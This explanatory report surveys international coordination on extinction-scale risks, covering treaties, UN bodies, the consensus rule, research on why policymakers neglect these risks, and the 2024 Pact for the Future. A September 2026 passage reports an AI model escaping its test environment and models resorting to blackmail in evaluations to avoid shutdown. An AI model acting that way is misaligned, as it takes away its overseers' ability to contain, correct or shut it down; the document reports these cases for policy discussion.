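# International coordination on extinction-scale risks from emerging technologies

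## What counts as an extinction-scale risk, and who can act on it internationally

An extinction-scale risk is one that could end humankind or permanently ruin its prospects. Academic writers mostly call it an existential risk. The usual technological candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and no government acting alone can remove the danger from any of them. A state that dismantles its own weapons is still exposed to its neighbours' weapons. It also bears the whole burden of its restraint while every other state shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. International coordination is the attempt to overcome this problem by agreeing on what all states will do or refrain from doing, and then making the agreement hold.

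### Two classes of risk

Definitions vary slightly between authors. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, call a risk existential if it could plausibly lead to human extinction or to a "drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress". Global catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes disasters humanity would survive. Rhodes and Kemp set its threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today.

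COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of the world's population. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office, that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. They also call the 10% threshold arbitrary. Some researchers prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, because that would distinguish such catastrophes from anything in recorded history. Critics add that the definition doesn't specify a period over which to count the deaths.

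In principle the two classes differ greatly, because people can rebuild and learn after a catastrophe but not after an extinction. Policy papers usually treat them together anyway, mainly because nobody can tell beforehand where a disaster would stop. A nuclear war might kill a tenth of humankind, or its smoke might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years and kill far more. Rhodes and Kemp are willing to count a global collapse as the lower bound of existential risk because nobody knows how one would unfold in a world full of weapons of mass destruction. The hazards also behave alike. Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate to a global scale, with climate change and AI as processes that could create or amplify others. Such hazards tend to grow exponentially, cross borders, overwhelm the usual emergency services and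 erode the trust that governments need to cooperate.

Food stocks and reconstruction plans are useful after a disaster with survivors, but protection against extinction depends almost entirely on prevention. A programme that covers both kinds of risk can easily end up concentrating on the one that is simpler to plan for.

### What an agreement binds states to

A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and then they ratify it, usually after a vote at home. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force and they become its states parties. An agreement can stall at any stage. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes its Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, and its assembly adopted the text on 20 May 2025, but it does not yet bind any country. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend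 negotiations* explains that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines and drugs that come from them. The annex was still unfinished in November 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

Treaties can also expire. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

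A resolution is a formal decision of an international body, and its force depends on which body passed it. Most resolutions are only recommendations. Even a conference of a treaty's parties often cannot add duties to the treaty by decision.

Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and resolutions that states agree to without a legal duty to follow them. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would force nobody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But leaders can agree on soft law quickly, and no parliament has to ratify it. Rhodes and Kemp also grant that declarations by groups such as the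 G20 can shape norms and build political momentum.

### What the United Nations can and cannot decide

Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly sets the UN's budget, creates committees and panels, and can open treaty negotiations. It can only make recommendations to member states.

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can give orders to member states, which must carry out its decisions under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Where the Council finds a threat to peace, it may impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can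 veto it. Those five also have the five largest nuclear arsenals, so the Council has almost no power over the states that matter most for nuclear risk.

The Secretariat, the UN's staff under the Secretary-General, can study a danger, publish a warning and call a meeting. The Secretary-General may bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and has a mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but he cannot bind a state to anything.

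Specialised agencies such as WHO and the International Telecommunication Union have their own founding treaties, members and budgets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, works in much the same way, though it is not formally a specialised agency. An agency can have real power, but only within its field. WHO's assembly, for example, can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. The telecommunication union has hosted yearly AI summits since 2017, but Rhodes and Kemp note that it regulates only systems such as radio infrastructure, and that efforts to widen its role in internet governance met resistance.

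### The consensus rule

Many international meetings decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if no participating state objects. A state can let a text pass without supporting it, but any single state can block it by objecting.

The consensus rule affects a text long before anyone uses the veto it provides. In spring 2026 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, spent four weeks reviewing it in New York. An early draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that all of this was gone by the last day. The chair still found no consensus on what was left, and AP's *Conference at UN to review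 nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that he did not say who had blocked it. This was the third review in a row to fail, though the treaty remains in force. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) says the parties last adopted a final document in 2010.

Defenders of the consensus rule argue that a majority cannot disarm a minority by outvoting it. Negotiators used a majority vote in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty since. Requiring consensus keeps powerful states in the negotiations, but it also lets them limit what the treaty contains.

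### How states govern each hazard

Rhodes and Kemp published their map of global catastrophic risk governance in 2019. The 2024 version is a republication, so its facts predate COVID-19. The map covers eight hazards: AI, asteroids, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, and risks not yet identified. For each, Rhodes and Kemp describe the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, and assess what these cover and leave out. They treat inequality and ecological collapse similarly, as conditions that make societies more vulnerable.

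Their main finding is that the amount of law on a hazard is a poor indicator of how well states control it. Many agreements cover nuclear war, and arsenals have shrunk under them, but not enough to rule out a nuclear winter. Climate change has even more institutions, but they plan for average warming and have no dedicated means of responding quickly if a tipping point approaches.

Biological weapons are firmly banned, but very few staff support the ban. In 2019 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no inspectors, while the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 employees and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Rhodes and Kemp found no international law on high-level machine intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches humans across most work. Developers' own safety work partly filled this gap, but Rhodes and Kemp cite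 a 2017 survey which found that only 15 of 45 projects to develop such AI were directly involved in safety research.

No treaty deals specifically with asteroids, but space agencies and astronomers share their data, watch the sky and plan deflection missions. Rhodes and Kemp think this works well on the technical side. This is probably because no state gains anything from an asteroid, so none has a reason to cheat. Super-volcanic eruptions get less coordination even though they are more likely. By Rhodes and Kemp's figures, they occur about once in 17,000 years, compared with once in several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact.

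If prevention fails, nearly every regime relies on the general international system for disaster relief, which the UN built mainly for natural disasters of ordinary size. No central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. Rhodes and Kemp call the whole arrangement fragmented because memberships and mandates overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

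The map depends on how its makers interpreted mandates and which gaps they judged important, and they describe it as representative, not exhaustive. Fragmentation is not always a fault. The asteroid network works without a world authority over it, and if a single body handled all risks, a single veto could block a great deal. The argument for a central body is strongest on foresight, because no office is responsible for noticing a risk that fits no existing mandate.

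International coordination has changed less since 2019 than the number of meetings would suggest. New START is no longer in force, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* found no agreed successor in November 2026. In 2022, states set up a working group on biological weapons whose topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that the group's ninth and penultimate session closed on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report. In April, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention through more than 300 laboratories. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he gave no documented evidence and that the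 convention has no binding verification system that could settle the matter. On AI, governments have issued summit declarations, and Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

The table shows the situation in late 2026, except for the rows on asteroids and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere), which are based on the 2019 survey.

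| Risk | Main body | Main agreement | Does it bind? | Is it verified? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA; UN Security Council | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 191 parties | Yes, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Partly: the IAEA inspects nuclear material, and nobody inspects the US and Russian arsenals | No cap on the two largest arsenals |
| Biological weapons | None; a small support unit | Biological Weapons Convention, 189 parties | Yes | No; states file voluntary yearly declarations | No means of settling an accusation |
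| Pandemics | WHO | International Health Regulations (2005); Pandemic Agreement (2025) | The Regulations do; the Agreement is not yet open for signature | Mostly by states' own reports | Weak national capacity to contain outbreaks; unfinished annex on pathogen sharing |
| Advanced AI | None with authority over it | None on catastrophic uses; summit declarations | No | No | No international rule on building the most capable systems |
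| Solar geoengineering | None; the Convention on Biological Diversity has taken it up | 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification; 2010 biodiversity decision against large-scale geoengineering | The 1976 convention does, for hostile uses only; the 2010 decision does not | No | No binding rule on civilian deployment; the US is outside the biodiversity convention |
| Asteroids (natural, for comparison) | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space | None specific; voluntary cooperation among space agencies | No | Little need: agencies share data openly | Preparing for an impact that nobody can prevent |

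### The steps of the task, and a test for each

To coordinate on a risk of this kind, policymakers have to notice it, agree on the facts, choose a forum, write a rule, check that states comply, pay for the arrangement, prepare for the emergencies it fails to prevent, and keep states from leaving. These steps come roughly in this order, and the test at each one is whether states changed their behavior or only their statements.

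Attention to a risk counts when it produces a staffed office with a budget, not just a line in a speech. Agreement on the facts counts when governments act on a finding they dislike, and a forum counts when they send negotiators with the authority to settle something. A rule counts when states take warheads out of service or a laboratory drops a project. Verification counts when inspectors are inside the facility. By that measure, it was failing in Iran in May 2026, when AP reported that the IAEA still had no access to the sites the United States had bombed the previous June. Funding counts once donors have transferred the money, an emergency plan counts once officials have rehearsed it, and membership counts when a state stays in even though leaving would suit it.

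The test is hard to apply because conduct can change for other reasons. States agreed on the convention against hostile environmental modification in 1976, and American research on changing the weather had fallen sharply by 1979. Rhodes and Kemp read this as an apparent success for the treaty. They may be right, but the timing alone does not show that the research would have continued without the treaty.

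Declarations can also precede action. The sentence about nuclear war in the Shenzhen declaration repeats one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued in Geneva in 1985. Two years later, they signed a treaty under which both countries destroyed an entire class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

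## Getting policymakers to attend to the risk

Policymakers have paid considerable attention to nuclear war but little to other extinction risks. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, counted 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN's digital library, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other risks, and existential risk as a category, rarely came up. The researchers concluded that the UN was neglecting them.

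The count only partly supports that conclusion because it measures vocabulary. It can miss an agency that has prepared for pandemics for years without describing them as a threat to human survival, and it can include resolutions that mention human survival but lead to no action.

There are four main explanations for the neglect. People misjudge risks of this kind, voters don't reward prevention, each state would rather let others pay for it, and no official has the job of dealing with the problem. Each needs a different remedy. Better information might correct a misjudgement, for example, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of a government that understands the danger and is waiting for other states to pay.

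### How people judge extinction

People often estimate how likely something is by recalling past cases of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works fairly well for floods but fails for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to record it.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how bad people think extinction would be. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this thought experiment, chose the difference between the second and third, since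 survivors could rebuild but with extinction humanity would also lose its entire future. Only 23% of the British participants (50 of 213) and 19% of the Americans (27 of 144) agreed with him.

Anyone who simply counts deaths will give the majority's answer, because going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. Insensitivity to the number of deaths therefore doesn't quite explain that answer. Most participants left out the future. When the researchers reminded them that a surviving humanity could go on for a very long time, the share who agreed with Parfit rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described that future as far better than the present, it rose to 77% and 67%.

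The participants were members of the public judging a hypothetical case, not officials dividing a budget. Their answers also don't fully explain why governments neglect the risk. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they rated funding its prevention as more important than funding areas such as education and health care. If governments followed those priorities, they would already be spending heavily on prevention.

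In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, even though people did not think extinction was a remote possibility. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among Americans and 15% in a Chinese sample. The median probability at which respondents said preventing extinction should become society's highest priority was much higher, at 30% and 40% respectively.

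The insensitivity to scale is easier to see here. If the importance of a risk were its probability multiplied by the number of deaths, a threat to all eight billion people would matter as much as a threat to a city of one million that was 8,000 times more likely. To try to make this difference in scale clearer, Coleman and colleagues asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans about a threat to such a city first. They set a lower threshold for extinction (a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half), but gave preventing it no higher priority relative to other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes changed neither the threshold nor the priority.

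That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win attention by explaining the arithmetic. However, the samples were online panels, and only 143 participants were Chinese. The researchers collected the data between July 2022 and March 2024, before the events of 2026 that put AI on front pages. They also acknowledge that they did not look closely at how much people favour those alive today. Someone who ranks health care above preventing extinction because they favour the living has a moral view and may not be making a mistake.

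### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on electoral incentives comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared US federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party, county by county, in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won none on average, although each dollar of it saved an estimated $15 in future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

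Presidents may gain more politically from disaster relief than from prevention, for several reasons. Relief usually goes directly to individuals, with news coverage, and the president in office can take the credit. A flood barrier benefits a whole district, perhaps long after the president who funded it has left office, and voters can't observe the damage they would have suffered without it. This last problem is worst for extinction-scale risks, because voters would never see the catastrophe that a successful policy had prevented.

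Surveys suggest that voters care about prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research in which people allotted 48% to preparedness, a far higher share than the United States spends. Majorities favoured prevention whatever their party, education or trust in government. Legislators may have misread voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically assume the public cares more about help after a disaster.

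These findings are compatible, since a person may want the government to prepare and still not vote on the issue, especially if she can't tell whether it spent the money well. To the extent that legislators underestimate how much their voters want preparation, the problem should be fairly easy to fix.

All of this research concerns familiar disasters in one country, so it provides little direct evidence about pathogens or AI. Electoral incentives also can't explain why governments that face no competitive elections neglect the same risks.

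### Why states wait for others to pay

To free-ride is to enjoy a protection that others pay for, and a little arithmetic shows why states are tempted to do it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and reduces the world's expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by $50 billion a year. The world's net gain is $40 billion a year. But a state that receives 15% of the benefit gains only $7.5 billion. If it paid for the measure alone, it would lose $2.5 billion a year, so it does nothing. It would need 20% of the benefit to break even.

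An agreement to share the cost solves only part of the problem. If every state pays in proportion to what it gains, this state pays $1.5 billion and comes out $6 billion ahead. If it then stops paying and the measure shrinks by 15% as a result, its benefit falls slightly, but it saves its whole contribution.

| Invented example, $ billion a year | State pays | State gains | State's net result | World's net result |
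|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state acts alone | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | +40 |
| All states pay their share | 1.5 | 7.5 | +6 | +40 |
| All the others pay and this state does not | 0 | 6.375 | +6.375 | +34 |

The state gains $375 million by dropping out, but the world as a whole loses $6 billion. Every dollar the state contributes returns 75 cents to itself and $4.25 to everyone else, so it is better off keeping the dollar whatever the others do. It no longer has this incentive to leave if the measure can't work at partial strength, because it would then lose the entire $6 billion by leaving. This is one argument for a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined.

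The real incentives are probably worse than those in the example. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, described existential risks as typically both transnational and intergenerational. Much of the benefit of reducing them would go to people not yet born, who have no government to count it for them. The example also leaves out rivalry. A state that holds back on a weapon or on AI gives up an advantage that its rival may then take.

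But free-riding can't be the whole explanation. A state that received 25% of the benefit would gain $12.5 billion and should be willing to pay for the whole measure itself. If a very large state won't take even a cheap precaution, either it doesn't believe in the risk or nobody in its government is responsible for thinking about it.

### A problem that is nobody's job

Few researchers have asked officials why these risks get so little attention. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others came from civil society and companies. All had roles related to AI or biotechnology.

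The researchers grouped the interviewees' views into four themes. Under "scepticism", they report a widespread view that existing arrangements are inadequate and that governments reform them only after a disaster. One senior adviser predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only once something had happened. "Realism" covers the limits set by national interests and institutional incentives. "Influence" is the belief that individual officials can still make a difference, especially before political positions have hardened. The last theme, "governance outside of government", covers the hopes interviewees placed in scientists, funders, investors and codes of conduct.

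Several interviewees described how a risk can be neglected without anyone deciding to ignore it. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments see emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. According to an intergovernmental civil servant, staff at the World Bank and WHO have little incentive to look at risk because they spend their time on mandates from member states, the daily news and rival agencies. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Even if an official takes up the cause, the finance ministry may have no standard definition of "preparedness" and so no way to judge a request for it.

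Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles and opportunities by the level at which they occur:

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Participants named no new ones | Action by individual officials; help for non-governmental organisations |
| Institutions | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; marginal status of the topic | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reforms |
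| Society and geopolitics | Economic competition; strategic competition | None |

Language and momentum appear in both columns because each can help or hinder. Established programmes tend to keep going, which protects old priorities but would also protect a new one once it had staff and money. Institutional reform is listed only as "possibly" because the interviewees rarely mentioned it. They did not suggest commissioners for future generations, for instance, and mostly looked for improvements outside government.

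Nathan and Hyams think that part of the neglect is almost accidental, and that people inside institutions can correct it. One interviewee, who works to influence legislators, helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research as a result. By this account, the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the issue. Competition between states is harder to correct because reformers would have to confront powerful interests that benefit from the status quo, which is why the table has an empty cell.

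Nathan and Hyams conducted sixteen interviews, which is enough to show what kinds of explanation officials give but not how common each one is, and they don't claim otherwise. They found participants through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts, so the group probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. It included no civil servants from the Chinese or Russian governments. COVID-19 arrived partway through, and at least one participant said they would have answered differently a year earlier.

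### Whether to talk about extinction

The interviewees disagreed about what to call the problem. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and strikes them as "too far out", and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like the terms risk managers already use. Another, who had left government for a non-governmental organisation, hoped the subject would become normal enough within three to five years that one could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

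Nathan and Hyams suggest that familiar terms are more likely to persuade officials, while starker language may help build the public support that larger reforms need. However, an official can agree to reduce "tail risk" without noticing that the tail includes extinction, and may then fund a plan for a disaster that leaves survivors.

The stark wording has also attracted critics. *Global existential risks* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, reported growing scepticism about the philosophical foundations of existential risk and the motives of some of its prominent supporters. It noted that the idea has gained momentum from technology billionaires and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Officials who use the term "existential risk" may therefore also have to defend the people who promote it.

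By 2026 the word "existential" was respectable at the UN, though in a looser sense than researchers use. Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters on 16 September that the world faced "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Few people who study extinction would include inequality, except as something that makes other dangers worse.

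### The dispute of September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers so that they won't turn it off, and he asked the countries involved in developing AI to agree on things it must never be allowed to do. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both examples had precedents. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, and more than one laboratory had published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail. *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (CNA, 2026) reported that Türk wrote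 to governments and companies a week later about "unprecedented risks".

*UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Guterres made AI a main subject of his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September and urged leaders to regulate it. He compared the task to the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* adds that he asked the leading AI states to tell each other about new safety risks and to cooperate on testing. Six days earlier, he had warned that a race to the bottom on safety could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He thought an AI summit made sense, but that there was no time to prepare one that month.

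On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Two days later, President Trump published six posts on the subject, by the count in Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that in one of them he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world.

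He wrote that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned that climate change would end the world. He added that China would not stand in AI's way and that Americans should not "kill the Golden Goose", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

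The argument from past warnings is weak. Every earlier prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be alive to discuss one that had come true. Climate change is a poor example anyway, because the scientific evidence for it is strong. Trump's question about industry leaders could also support the opposite conclusion, since a warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest usually deserves more weight. That doesn't mean anyone should take the companies' word for it. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Evan Greer, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who believes the technology is dangerous but suspects company leaders of wanting to write the rules themselves.

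Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the president used "hoax" to mean that people are not all going to be dead in ten years. Someone could accept this much narrower claim and still think the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to justify expensive precautions.

### Attention or willingness

President Trump wrote six posts about the risk from AI in one day, so for AI, at least, attention is no longer the main obstacle at the top of the US government. His posts show two other obstacles. He denies that the risk is real, and he cites growth and competition with China as reasons for pressing ahead, which he could still hold if he changed his mind about the risk.

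Those two obstacles need different treatment. In the invented example, a government that puts the expected loss at zero has no reason to pay even $1.5 billion, however fairly the others share the cost, and only evidence it trusts could change its mind. A government that accepts the full $50 billion estimate may still refuse because it expects a rival to cheat, and it will want a way to check that the rival is complying. A leader's posts are also not a settled estimate of the risk. Trump later said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

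Climate policy suggests that belief isn't enough to make policymakers act, either. Nathan and Hyams note that policymakers have long accepted that climate change is a problem, and that the puzzle is why senior officials who accept the science still don't act decisively. Speeches like those of Guterres and Türk may therefore achieve less than their supporters hope, but they make it easier for a junior official to raise the subject, which was what the interviewee with the four-star general wanted.

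For extinction-scale risks other than AI, getting policymakers' attention may still be the first obstacle. Engineered pathogens were not among the three existential threats Guterres named. AI became a leading topic after models had escaped their test environments and the heads of the companies had called for caution, which fits the interviewees' complaint that governments wait for something to go wrong. With a dangerous pathogen, there might be no such warning before it spread. This possible lack of warning is a large part of the case for a UN body responsible for all extinction-scale risks.

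## Giving extinction-scale risks as a class a place in the United Nations

The UN has separate bodies for disarmament, disease and disaster relief, but none responsible for extinction-scale risks as a whole. Since 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres has tried to get member states to treat these risks as one class. In 2024 they accepted some of his language and a few of his smaller proposals. But they have not created a standing body for these risks, and by August 2026 they had not agreed to fund an official to speak for future generations.

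### What Guterres proposed in 2021

When the UN turned 75 in 2020, its members asked Guterres how they should respond to current and future challenges. He answered in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which ranges from vaccines to outer space. Only a few of its 60 pages concern extinction, but they treat it as a general problem. Guterres wrote that nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to end itself, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals have since added to the danger. He wanted better definitions of "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" but didn't want to wait for them. He argued that new measures should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", since nobody knows which disaster will come next.

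Guterres's proposals were modest. The UN would give its members a report on global risks every five years, and a "Futures Lab" would collect data and help governments plan for the long term. States would adopt a declaration on future generations. A Special Envoy would represent the people expected to be born over the coming century, and an Emergency Platform would bring leaders together in a global crisis without becoming a permanent body. His most ambitious idea was for the envoy to explore with member states whether the Trusteeship Council could speak for future generations. The council is a main organ of the UN, but it has had nothing to do since the last territory in its care became independent in 1994.

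None of this would let anyone restrain a government or close a laboratory. States would have had to consent to any new powers over them, so Guterres probably asked for what he thought he could get. People who worked on extinction risks were still pleasantly surprised. finm and ab (2021) wrote in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a summary for effective altruists, that the report seemed to show "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN".

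### The disaster-risk office's case for a single class

Two years later, Stauffer and colleagues responded to Guterres's request for a better definition in their briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office. They used 254 responses to an expert survey to identify the hazards that could escalate to a global scale, and argued that governments could organise themselves around what these hazards have in common.

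The briefing pairs each of ten shared characteristics with a weakness in government and a past disaster. For instance, it pairs exponential growth with inadequate preparedness and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. WHO and the affected countries were slow to recognise the outbreak, and more than 11,000 people died. For technologies that develop faster than their rules, the example is the 2011 research in which two groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. A future hazard will probably share some of these characteristics even if nobody can predict what it will be, so an institution designed around them might be useful against it.

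This is a good argument for treating the risks as a class, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Not every hazard on the list shares the same characteristics. A volcanic eruption, for example, doesn't have a technological origin. The example disasters, which include Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, also fell far short of a global catastrophe. They show that governments fail in similar ways at ordinary scales, and the authors had to extrapolate to larger ones.

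Stauffer and colleagues wanted the organisations already responsible for these risks to analyse and plan together, and did not recommend a new UN body. Within governments, they thought central departments should handle these risks, because emergency agencies already have enough to do. They also wanted governments to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing, and to build them into existing contingency plans.

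The disaster-risk office and the International Science Council had commissioned a longer review to prepare for this briefing, but it came out two years after the briefing. In that review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found that states still govern these risks hazard by hazard. They thought it almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for a global catastrophe, because none has happened yet.

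Sundaram and Mani also describe a method for analysing different hazards together, which Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed in 2018. An analyst asks which vital system would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why prevention or mitigation would not work. A large asteroid becomes a catastrophe if nobody can deflect it and its dust spreads widely, blocking the sunlight that crops need. Smoke from a nuclear war could ruin harvests similarly, so one plan for producing food without much sunlight would help in both cases. But the plan would help only survivors, and preventing a nuclear war has almost nothing in common with deflecting an asteroid.

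### What states adopted in 2024

Guterres had also proposed a Summit of the Future, with separate discussions of major risks and of future generations. It opened in New York on 22 September 2024, and that day the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations.

In the introduction to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of state and government say that they are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks". But none of the Pact's 56 numbered actions is about existential risks as a class. The Pact covers nuclear weapons under peace and security, and most of what states agreed about AI is in the digital annex. It has no chapter on major risks, although states also adopted a declaration on future generations.

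The Declaration commits states to very little that anyone could check. For example, it calls for "an organizational culture that is future-oriented" across the UN. States only took note of Guterres's proposal for an envoy, so he still needed money from them.

Even these texts were hard to agree on. *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (PassBlue, 2024) reports that negotiators fought over every sentence of the Declaration for months. *Pact for the Future* (UN News, 2024) reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty. Russia's representative, Sergey Vershinin, complained that states had promised to settle the text by consensus beforehand and had not done so, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider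 the amendment. It then adopted the Pact without a vote, according to United Nations records.

Both sides in that dispute have a point. Russia was right that the agreement was not unanimous in any ordinary sense, but a small group of states failed to stop the text, as they easily could have under a strict consensus rule. The Assembly could adopt it over their objections because the Pact is soft law, though it could not have bound Russia to a treaty that way.

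### What the UN has carried out since

Two weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, said that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks", according to United Nations University. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the UN had completed terms of reference and a budget proposal for the post by July 2025, but that the member states' budget committee had declined to fund it in June. The proposed budget for 2026 left it out. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and UN80, its current programme of reforms and savings. An informal working group of the Assembly, led by Jamaica and New Zealand, has since taken up the wider question.

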